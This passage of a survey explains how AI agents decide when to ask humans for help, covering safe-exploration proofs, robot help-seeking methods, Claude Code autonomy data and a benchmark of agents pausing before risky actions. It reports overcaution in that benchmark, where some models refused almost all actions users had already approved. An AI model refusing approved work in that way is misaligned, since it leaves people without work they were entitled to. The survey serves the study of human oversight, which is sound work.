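The omitted constants can be large. Having ten times as many hypotheses raises both bounds more than thirtyfold. The bound on delegations grows about thirtyfold if the adviser takes the best action one time in 1,000 rather than one time in ten. The designers must also fix the horizon in advance, and the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

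### When no situation repeats exactly

A deployment agent will never see a server in exactly the same condition twice, so a method that learns about each state separately may have to ask for advice forever. The system needs a way to apply what the adviser did in one state to similar ones.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each state as a point in a space of *n* dimensions and assume what they call local generalization. Let μ(*s*, *x*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the system takes action *x* in state *s*, and let π(*s*) be the action that the adviser (their term is "mentor") would take there. Then, for any two states *s* and *s′*:

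|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × distance between *s* and *s′*

The constant *L* sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable as the system moves away from the state where the advice was given. If the adviser's choice was safe in one state, it is nearly as safe in a state close by. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry much the same risk of cancer.

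This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions the system asks its adviser grows more slowly than time, then in the worst case the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even when the adviser never would. They divide the possible states into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

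Small risks add up over many rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 sections and the system asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it errs in about 450,000 rounds. With *L* = 1, local generalization limits the average risk of catastrophe from each error to 1 in 40,000. But with 450,000 errors at that risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

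The adviser's choices must therefore follow a pattern that the system can learn. Her policy has to belong to a known class with a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit. With the VC dimension, the states also can't be too concentrated in a small region. The 2024 paper proves that under these conditions, the system's extra risk compared with the adviser and the rate at which it asks for advice both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

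An agent that never touches the database avoids catastrophe but is useless. The 2024 paper left open whether a system could also earn high reward without resets, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answered this a year later. They measure regret by running the system and the adviser separately from the same starting state, so the measure counts the reward a system loses by entering Hell, even though nothing better is available once it is there.

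### From prediction to reward in three steps

The proof starts with a much easier problem, in which a program predicts the adviser's next action and receives the right answer after every guess. Known algorithms make very few errors on this problem over *T* rounds. The proof then extends this result to the hard problem through three reductions, each a proof that any solution to one problem yields a solution to another.

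If the program receives the right answer in only about *k* of the *T* rounds, chosen at random, the bound on its errors grows by a factor of roughly *T*/*k*.

Second, the system checks how familiar the state is. It takes the predicted action only if the adviser once chose that action in a state within distance *r* of the current one. Otherwise it asks her what she would do and does that. The system still makes errors, but because of local generalization, each adds at most *L* × *r* to the risk of catastrophe.

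Third, the proof extends the result about catastrophe to reward. The system can earn less reward than the adviser because it ends up in worse states or because it takes worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues use the catastrophe result to bound both losses, and find that the total shortfall in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on the added risk. This step requires no change to the algorithm.

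For one dimension and 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the paper's settings give *k* = 1 million and *r* = 0.0001. The prediction program then makes about 100 errors, each adding 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of 0.01. Multiplying this total by the number of rounds gives a shortfall of about 1 million, or 1% of the maximum reward. The system also asks about 1 million questions, one for every 100 rounds.

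Both figures grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). This is always slower than *T* itself, but only barely when there are many dimensions, because the adviser's answers have to cover the whole space. Leaving out constants again, the formula gives:

| Dimensions | Questions as a share of 100 million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 43% | 10⁴⁴ |
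| 100 | 91% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Describing the condition of a company's servers surely takes more than ten numbers, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the deployment agent. But it is an upper limit, and a real system might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that examples from before deployment could improve the bounds significantly, because the system would no longer have to ask questions across the entire space. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

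A weakness of the familiarity check that matters more for warnings is that the system must measure distances between states perfectly and observe everything relevant about them. Suppose the agent's description of a table comes from the notes, which nobody has updated. The table now holds customer orders, but to the agent it looks just like dozens of unused tables that the adviser has deleted in the past, so the agent treats the state as familiar and deletes the table without asking. This is another case of the broken-leg problem. A system that asks only when a situation looks unfamiliar won't ask about a fact missing from its inputs, so the engineer needs a way to warn it unprompted.

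### A system that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use pessimism to keep the system safe, whereas the methods so far keep it close to what the adviser has done or might do. Their system assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects models from most to least likely until their combined probability exceeds some level β (beta), such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across these models.

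A system this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets an adviser act in its place. To decide when, it draws one world-model and one model of the adviser at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward she would get if both were correct. It defers to her if that reward exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the system eventually does at least as well as the adviser and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

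If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic system will probably never be the first to cause it, even if its designers couldn't have described it in advance. The proof uses a twin of the true world-model. For the event "customer orders become unrecoverable", the twin makes exactly the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs, after which reward is zero forever. Until then, every observation fits both models equally well, so a pessimistic enough system keeps the twin under consideration. In the worst case the system considers, causing the event then earns nothing, so it either does something else or defers to the adviser.

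The chance that the system is the first to cause the event is at most:

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the system's initial belief in the true model, and *c* is the twin's initial probability as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, a β of 99.999% keeps the chance below 1%. With a β of 95%, the formula gives 50, which is no guarantee. Letting the adviser make all the decisions for a period can raise *w* before the system takes over.

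The result applies to harmless new events as well as disasters, so the system relies on the adviser to be the first to do many useful things. It can still outperform her at things she has already done. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, she chooses between two safe actions by tossing a coin, and the system learns to favour the one that yields more reward.

The method requires impractical amounts of computation, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the system takes to approach it. Cohen and Hutter also compare the reward the system earns with what the adviser would earn from the system's current position. A system already in a trap would pass that test, so protection from traps has to come from the result about unprecedented events.

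### What the proofs assume about the adviser

| Work | The adviser | What the system needs at the start | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and has some minimum chance of taking an optimal action in every state | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Close to the best possible reward over long horizons |
| Cohen and Hutter | May follow any policy on the system's list, but must never cause the catastrophe in question | A list of world-models, possibly infinite, that includes the truth | Eventually matches the adviser from its current position, and is probably never the first to cause a given event |
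| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Follows a learnable pattern that carries over to similar states | The class of possible patterns and a measure of similarity | Avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the adviser |
| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues | As in the row above | As in the row above | Earns nearly as much per round as the adviser |

One objection is that no such adviser exists, since people do enter traps. An engineer who trusted the out-of-date notes might delete the live table herself. She would then not be sane in Kosoy's sense, and the proof would not apply. A system using Kosoy's method could learn from her that deletion is safe.

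The guarantees in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues don't require a perfect adviser, but they ensure only that the system will do nearly as well as she does. The system learns from her answers and never uses rewards, so it cannot discover that she is wrong. According to the 2024 paper, a guarantee of this kind is of little use if she is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the application.

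The objection is weaker if it means that the adviser must recognise every trap, because the proofs require her only to avoid traps, which can be much easier. An engineer who uses only twenty familiar commands may never destroy a database, even if she couldn't say which of a thousand other commands would. Cohen and Hutter draw this distinction when they discuss systems that rely on a person to step in. The person might not see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, but she would be unlikely to carry it out herself because it is so complicated.

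Anthropic's testers often missed a danger in a machine's proposal, but they might not have typed the dangerous command themselves. A system may therefore get safer answers by asking "What would you do here?" than by asking "May I do this?", though Anthropic's experiment didn't compare the two questions.

A person who acts safely in her own work may not do so in a situation that the machine has created. Kosoy's definition covers every state, including those the person would never have reached alone. In an online discussion of the method, a critic asked why anyone should assume that such an adviser exists, and Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. Someone who takes over from a machine can't see the reasoning behind its earlier steps, so she may not be sane then, even if she would have been sane working alone.

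Kosoy proposed that the adviser keep a diary of her reasoning as she works. The system learns to act as she would at her best, so it has to keep the diary too, and she can read it and carry on when the system delegates to her. The critic objected that she may also fail when the system is changing the world in ways she doesn't understand, for example by building a nuclear reactor. The system could explain its plan in the diary first, but the critic thought this amounted to requiring it to be transparent. Kosoy largely agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the method itself rather than from a separate technique. The adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how reactors work, so the system wouldn't either.

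The reply is promising, but it was an informal suggestion, and Kosoy said a formal analysis still had to be done. The reply also assumes that the adviser can follow the diary. This seems realistic for the deployment agent, because an engineer can read a page of notes on why a table appears to be unused, but less realistic for a plan that would take her a month to understand.

Kosoy's proof and the two by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the adviser's choices depend only on the current state, so that her thousandth answer is as good as her first. Cohen and Hutter let her behaviour change over time but still assume that she never causes the catastrophe. The lower refusal rate late in Anthropic's test sessions suggests that real advisers may not be so consistent. The algorithms request advice less often over time, which should help, but they request it most at the beginning, when they have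 learned least. An adviser who answers several hundred questions in the first week may lose her good judgement before the week is over.

Kosoy describes the strong assumptions as a starting point, to be relaxed once the simplified problem is solved. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows how hard this could be. It considers a system that learns which actions people prefer from several sources whose total error stays within some budget. In one of its constructions, one action is slightly better than the other, but every source answers at random. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, the budget is 100, and the better action is preferred 10 percentage points more often. The random answers differ from the truth by at most 0.1 per episode, so they stay within the budget. However many sources there are, the system learns nothing from them, so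 it picks the worse action in about 500 episodes and loses 0.1 each time, for a total regret of about 50.

In that construction the loss is limited, because each mistake affects only one episode. Kosoy's two environments have no episodes. If the adviser answers at random there, the system is guessing again, and if it guesses wrong on the first move, it loses all its later reward.

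## How robots and software agents decide to ask

The advisers in those proofs answer every question. But a robot that stops at an office door to ask for help may find nobody in, or may interrupt someone busy who gives it the wrong answer. A practical rule for when to ask has to allow for these possibilities.

### Helpers who may be out, busy or wrong

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, planned routes for a robot that drives around an office building and sometimes loses track of where it is. It can then ask the person in the nearest office. She tells it where it is, not which way to go, so the robot still makes the decision. The robot's plan uses four facts about each helper:

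- her location, since she can help only from her own office
- her availability, which is the chance that she answers
- her accuracy, which is the chance that her answer is right
- the cost of interrupting her, which the robot pays only if she answers.

In a small test problem, a robot has a 75% chance of arriving at one junction and a 25% chance of arriving at another, and the correct turn differs between them. The correct turn adds 10 to its reward, the wrong turn subtracts 10, and asking subtracts 1. If the robot acts on its best guess, its expected reward is 5 (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10). If it asks someone who is always right, its reward is 9. The question is worth asking because the answer raises the expected reward by 5, which is the value of information, and asking subtracts only 1.

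If the helper is right with probability *q*, following her answer earns an average of 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) − 1. This is more than the 5 the robot would average by guessing only if *q* is above 80%. A helper who is right 75% of the time is no more accurate than the robot's own guess, so asking her would leave the robot 1 worse off on average.

Availability doesn't affect this threshold, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that people who don't respond weren't bothered. The robot can therefore try someone who is probably out. This assumption seems optimistic, since a knock can break a person's concentration even if she ignores it. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the same person will repeat her answer, whereas a second reading from a noisy sensor may correct the first.

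The robot has to learn each helper's availability and accuracy as it works. When nobody answers and the robot is unsure of its location, it can't tell whose door it is at, so the algorithm counts the missed answer partly against the helper at each place the robot might be. Someone who is always in is then marked down for an empty office nearby, and the estimates may never converge to the true values. In a simulation with two helpers, though, the algorithm estimated their availability at 67% and 41%, close to the true figures of 70% and 40%.

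Learning about the helpers also reduces the robot's reward. The robot averaged 3.0 per run, against 5.6 for one that knew the true values from the start. A robot that never tried random actions to learn more averaged 4.7. Rosenthal and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict the statement in their introduction that their algorithm earns more than this alternative. They still prefer their algorithm because the alternative did very badly whenever it started on the path with the less available helper.

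They also modelled part of their own building, using data on who was usually in. The planned route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to answer. A software agent could do something similar by running a risky update while the engineer is at her desk rather than at 3 a.m.

### Calling for help when stuck

A robot may also fail to notice that it needs help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to call a person when they could not recover alone, for example after knocking an object off a table. The researchers call such a state irreversible, but a person can put the object back, so it isn't a trap in the sense used here.

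The PAINT method trains a neural network to estimate the probability that the robot can still recover. If the estimate falls below 50%, the robot asks a person for a reset. The person resets the scene and labels some of the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible, and the network trains on these labels. During training, the robot receives less reward in an irreversible state than for the worst possible result on the task, so it learns to avoid such states.

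Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the moment it got stuck rather than label every state. She looks at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 25,000 steps takes about 15 labels.

In two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one for every 25,000 steps. They also needed 1,021 and 2,083 labels, so the person still had a lot of work to do. Xie and colleagues didn't test the method on physical robots.

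The 50% cut-off makes sense only if a needless call for help is as bad as a missed one, which is rarely true. Suppose a reset takes a minute of someone's time, while a robot that gets stuck unnoticed wastes a 480-minute night of training. The robot should then call whenever the chance that it is stuck exceeds about 0.2% (1/480).

Xie and colleagues warn that if the robot first meets irreversible states late in training, the network may misclassify them and delay the call for help. A bigger problem for an agent that handles real data is that PAINT learns which states are irreversible by entering some of them, and it asks for help afterwards. This works when a robot drops a mug on the floor, but not when an agent deletes customer orders that have no backup.

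### Asking when more than one option remains

A robot can also ask before it acts. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan a robot's next step. In their example, a person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, but it shouldn't ask about every instruction.

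Their method, KnowNo, has the model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score, which is its probability of being correct according to the model. Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take the scores at face value. It compares them with past cases, using a technique called conformal prediction:

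1. Collect past cases, such as 400, and have a person mark the correct option in each.
2. Record the score that the model gave to each correct option.
3. Choose a target, such as 85%. Sort the 400 scores from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the cut-off (85% of 401, rounded up).
4. In a new case, keep every option that scores at least as high as the cut-off.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

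Suppose the cut-off is 0.30. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35, two unlikely steps 0.07 and 0.03, and the fifth option almost nothing. Both bowls are above the cut-off, so the robot asks the person to choose between them. With a cut-off of 0.40, only the plastic bowl would qualify, and the robot would go ahead without asking. With a cut-off of 0.05, it would offer three options.

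If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. So the robot keeps the correct option at least 85% of the time. If the person always picks the correct option when she sees it, the robot also chooses the right step at least 85% of the time.

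This holds no matter how bad the model's scores are. A model that often gives the correct option a low score ends up with a low cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with the older GPT-3.5, the robot's plans in a kitchen task were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases that the designers might have collected, so the rate they get with their own set could be lower. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% on later cases, they would have to calibrate for about 89%.

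If each step of a five-step plan has an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole plan is right only 44% of the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It gives each past task the lowest score among its correct steps, so a task whose correct steps scored 0.80, 0.45 and 0.60 gets 0.45. A cut-off based on these task scores has the chosen probability of keeping every correct step of a new task.

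Ren and colleagues tested the method on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and the other moved and threw away items in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that added options in order of score until their combined score passed a set level. The table shows how often the plan was right and how often the robot asked for help.

| Method | Sorting: plans right | Sorting: steps with a question | Kitchen: plans right | Kitchen: cases with a question |
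|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 41% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 87% | 81% |
| KnowNo | 76% | 58% | 87% | 67% |

KnowNo asked less often for the same accuracy, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of trials in the sorting task. Ren and colleagues deliberately filled these tasks with ambiguous instructions, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

### When the guarantee lapses

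The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the ones used for calibration. If the designers calibrate a robot in one kitchen and move it to a hospital, the 85% guarantee no longer holds. The text the model reads also has to describe the scene correctly, and the robot has to be physically able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

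The person must also answer correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and she picks the wrong option in 10% of those, the success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points. Ren and colleagues leave human error for later work. Their robot must also follow the person's choice, whereas the office robot used the person's answer only to learn where it was and then decided for itself.

Even when all these conditions hold, 85% is an average over cases. If 10% of cases are unusual and the robot gets all of them wrong, it can still reach 85% by being right in about 94% of the rest. The guarantee also counts all failures equally. If the robot asks but the correct option is missing from its list, the person stops it and loses a little time. If only the metal bowl remains on the list, the robot doesn't ask and may start a fire.

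The deployment agent could fail in the second way. Its notes list the table as unused, so it might score "delete" at 0.97 and every other option below the cut-off. Like the familiarity check in the previous section, KnowNo misses a danger when nothing in the system's information points to it.

### How often a coding agent asks

Language-model agents usually decide whether to stop and ask based on their training and instructions, without an explicit formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on this behavior in Claude Code, using data from about 500,000 sessions in late 2025 and early 2026.

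Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the model can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic cautions that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also affect how often it asks.

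The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, clarified a vague request in 13%, asked for missing passwords or access in 12%, and sought approval in 11%. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In these cases, the user had something to add and the agent hadn't asked for it. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified these stops and interruptions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying conversations.

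Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each action. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

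An agent that relies on people to interrupt it needs somebody watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Few people will watch an agent for 45 minutes in case it makes a mistake, so questions from the agent matter more as turns get longer.

### Stopping for a stated reason

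These figures measure how often the agent asked, but not how often it should have. Testing that requires cases where the right response is known in advance, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite AgentBench, which scores database tasks by comparing the final state of the data with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked.

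Their alternative, published in June 2026, is informed abstention. The agent pauses before a specific action, names what is missing, and takes a step to obtain it. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the action requires | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when the company employs two Sarahs | Ask which Sarah |
| Confirmation of the current state | The agent has restarted a server but doesn't know whether it came back | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if this doesn't settle it |
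| Permission | A $5,000 payment that nobody has explicitly approved | State exactly what it will do and ask for approval |

The action's requirements, rather than the model's confidence, determine when the agent asks. A payment tool that needs an employee number will block a call without one, even if the model is sure which Sarah the user means. KnowNo would let a model that was confident enough pay the wrong Sarah. The company also decides in advance which actions need approval, so the agent can't choose to skip asking.

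Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 tasks, something was missing and the agent was supposed to stop. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything and explicitly approved the action. Each model ran under three conditions: no policy on pausing, written instructions to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive actions, and "checkpoints", which are software checks that run before each tool call. Each pair of figures below gives the share of hazardous actions that were blocked, then the share of approved actions that went ahead.

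| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

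Written instructions made every model block a larger number of hazardous actions, but GPT-4o and the two Claude models then refused almost everything, including actions the user had already confirmed. The checkpoints blocked the largest number of hazardous actions for all seven models and let through the largest number of approved actions for six of them. The exception was Llama, which went ahead with 18 of the 24 approved actions instead of 22.

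Some of this may be due to how Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian set up the test. The prompt for the "no policy" condition told the models to proceed efficiently and "not delay", which is an instruction to avoid asking. The checkpoint prompt had an extra line telling the models not to ask again once the user had confirmed. This line may explain much of GPT-4o's recovery from 4% to 92%, and a fairer comparison would have added it to the written instructions too.

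There were also only 24 approved actions, so a single task changes the result by about 4 percentage points. The 144 tasks consisted of 24 originals and five paraphrases of each. If the approved actions followed the same pattern, they represent just four different situations. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call their evidence preliminary, and it supports putting the checks in software more strongly than it supports any particular percentage.

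### The price of asking too often

Because frequent prompts lead users to approve out of habit, an agent that asks more isn't necessarily safer.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. An agent that asked before every action would ask about 40 questions per session, compared with about four if it asked once per turn.

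Asking only before irreversible actions would reduce the number of questions much further. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible. If the same share applied to Claude Code, an agent following this rule would ask roughly one question every three sessions. The 0.8% estimate comes from a different mix of uses, and Claude made it by looking at single actions, so the true figure could be quite different.

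The hard part is identifying those actions without stopping many others. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 sensitive actions, of which 10 lack something important. Checks that catch 90% of the bad actions and let through 80% of the good ones, roughly as in the test above, would stop 9 bad actions and 198 good ones, so only about 4% of the stops would be justified. Even if 92% of good actions went ahead, the best rate in the test, the figure would be about 10%. A user who learned that most stops are unjustified would have reason to approve requests without reading them.

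Informed abstention reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the agent pauses and names the missing item, the user knows what to look for, so responding takes less effort than it would for a general "Are you sure?" The agent can also resolve some gaps by checking for itself. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that companies can adjust how explicit an approval has to be. A strict setting suits payments and deletions, where a mistake is far worse than an extra question, and a looser one suits routine work.

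What the agent asks about also matters. Anthropic ran a classifier on transcripts of the same Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who have left the details to the agent probably have little to add about a single command. They are more likely to know whether the task should be done at all.

The deployment agent could pass all three checks. The request to clean up unused tables names the table, the server responds normally, and the user has approved the deletion. The agent would detect the orders that arrived this morning only if the company required another check, such as whether anyone has written to the table in the past day. Designers can add checks like this only for dangers they think of.

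## How advice enters the system's decision

When the engineer types "Stop, that table is live", her message can affect the agent's actions only by changing something the agent uses to make decisions. Designers can choose among several places for the message to make that change, and their choice determines how many decisions a mistaken warning affects and for how long.

A reinforcement learning system usually works in four stages. It receives rewards and uses them to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward it expects after taking that action. These estimates determine its policy, which is the probability of choosing each action in each state. Finally, it picks an action. Najar and Chetouani sort methods of using advice by which of these stages each method changes.

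### Reward, value, policy or action

Suppose an agent deletes or archives old log files every night. Deleting is harmless and earns a reward of 5, while archiving uses storage and earns 4.5. The agent has learned both values correctly, so it usually deletes. One night, an engineer mistakes the files for audit records and warns that deleting them is harmful. The example is invented, but the four methods come from the survey.

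| Where the warning acts | What the wrong warning does | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Lowers the estimated value of deleting, and sometimes of the steps that lead to it | Until enough further deletions go ahead without a warning |
| Estimated value | Lowers the estimated value of deleting only | Until later rewards correct the estimate |
| Policy | Makes deleting less likely, whatever the agent's estimates | Until rewards or opposite advice reverse it |
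| Single action | Makes the agent archive that night's files, at a cost of 0.5 | One night |

If the warning changes the reward, designers might count it as −10, so that the night's deletion earns −5 instead of 5. An agent that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward then lowers the value of deleting from 5 to 4. That is below the 4.5 it estimates for archiving, so it switches to archiving. Seven more deletions without a warning would bring the estimate for deleting back above 4.5, but the agent no longer has a reason to delete anything. If it picks between the two actions at random on 1% of nights, those seven deletions take about 1,400 nights, or nearly four years.

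The agent also credits earlier steps with the rewards that follow them. If it has to open a maintenance tool before deleting, and the tool has no other use, a false warning about deletion teaches it to avoid the tool as well. Inconsistent advice is also a problem. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an algorithm that counts a person's approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

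Methods that use a warning to change estimated values treat it as a judgment of one action and don't apply it to earlier steps. Najar and Chetouani cite experiments by Knox and Stone in which this interpretation suited human feedback better than treating it as an ordinary reward. Advice can also change values through general rules. In one system they describe, an if-then rule raises or lowers an action's value by a constant whenever its condition holds. A mistaken rule affects every state that meets its condition until the rule is removed.

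Some methods that act on the policy change the agent's preferences permanently. Others build a separate model of what the adviser approves of and combine it with the agent's own estimates only when the agent chooses an action. The agent's estimates for the log files then stay at 5 and 4.5, so designers who discover that the engineer was wrong can discard the model of her approval without retraining the agent. Several methods also reduce the weight of advice over time, which limits the damage from wrong warnings but also weakens the effect of correct ones.

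Advice that is applied to a single action doesn't change anything the agent has stored. The mistake about the log files therefore does very little harm, but a correct warning also protects the table for only one night, and the agent may plan the same deletion the next day. Najar and Chetouani give an example in which a robot carries out a weighted average of its own action and its supervisor's. Averaging is reasonable for a speed, but if the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the supervisor says right, the average may take it into the obstacle.

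The damage can still outlast the advice, since a single false all-clear can lead the agent into a trap.

### Policy shaping

The best-known method of keeping the adviser's opinion separate comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*. A person watches a learning agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count, *D*, of approvals minus disapprovals. It also has a figure, *C*, for the probability that any one label is correct. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) gives the advice term as:

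advice term = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

The agent multiplies this term by the probability it would have given the action without advice. It does the same for every other action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent would delete with probability 0.7 and keep with probability 0.3, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time has labelled deletion "wrong" twice. *D* is −2, so the advice term for deletion is 0.8⁻²/(0.8⁻² + 0.2⁻²), or 0.059. Nobody has commented on keeping, so its term is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its advice term gives 0.041 for deletion and 0.15 for keeping. After rescaling, the probability of deletion falls from 70% to 21.5%. A single warning would have lowered it to 48%, and three to 7%.

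This calculation assumes that a warning against deletion provides no information about keeping. If exactly one of the two actions is right, each warning against deletion is also evidence for keeping. The advice terms then become 0.059 and 0.941, and the probability of deletion falls to 12.7%. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses a version of the formula that gives this second answer. The difference matters little with two warnings, but designers should know which assumption they have made.

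The formula works for unreliable advisers as long as *C* is correct. If *C* is 0.5, the advice term is always 0.5, so labels from someone who guesses have no effect. If *C* is below 0.5, a warning makes the action more likely, since the adviser is usually wrong. But if designers enter 0.8 for someone who is guessing, her two random warnings cut the probability of deletion by more than two thirds.

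The formula also treats every label as an independent judgement. If an engineer types "stop" five times because nothing has happened, she is repeating one judgement, but the formula counts five. With *C* at 0.8, her messages would lower the probability of deletion from 70% to under 0.5%. Asking one of the office robot's helpers twice was useless for the same reason.

A confident agent, however, may hardly respond. If it starts out 99% in favour of deleting, one warning lowers this to 97.5%. But with the made-up costs from the first section, a 0.25% chance that the table is live is enough to justify stopping. Policy shaping combines two opinions about which action is best, but it ignores how much worse one mistake is than the other, except where the agent's own preferences already reflect this.

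According to Najar and Chetouani, policy shaping did better than three rival ways of using the same feedback, including adding it to the reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that those results came from synthetic feedback, and that later work validated the method with human trainers. According to Erskine and colleagues, the method is limited because designers have to know *C* in advance, it allows for only one adviser, and it needs a lot of feedback before performance improves. Their version estimates the reliability of several advisers as it goes, and asks only about the actions the agent is least sure of. They report faster learning in most of their tasks, though with simulated advisers.

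People's labels may also change meaning during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes feedback that depends on how well the agent currently performs, so the same action can earn praise early on and criticism later. A trainer might approve of a robot's first clumsy attempt to pick up a cup, then disapprove of an identical attempt a week later. Policy shaping would count one approval and one disapproval, giving a *D* of zero, even though the trainer now clearly disapproves.

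The biggest limitation for warnings is that the labels refer to actions the agent has already taken, so the first deletion goes ahead. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) keeps the multiplication but supplies the advice before each action, so the advice can stop or redirect the agent in time. The adviser in its experiments was a programmed rule rather than a person. The same formula can implement a veto as well as advice, because an action with an advice term of zero has a final probability of zero, however strongly the agent prefers it.

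### Allowing for uncertain advice

In policy shaping, *C* is the same for everything an adviser says, but the engineer may be sure about one table and unsure about another. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) give each piece of advice its own uncertainty. They point out that a probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the adviser has no idea. Their method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that sum to 1.

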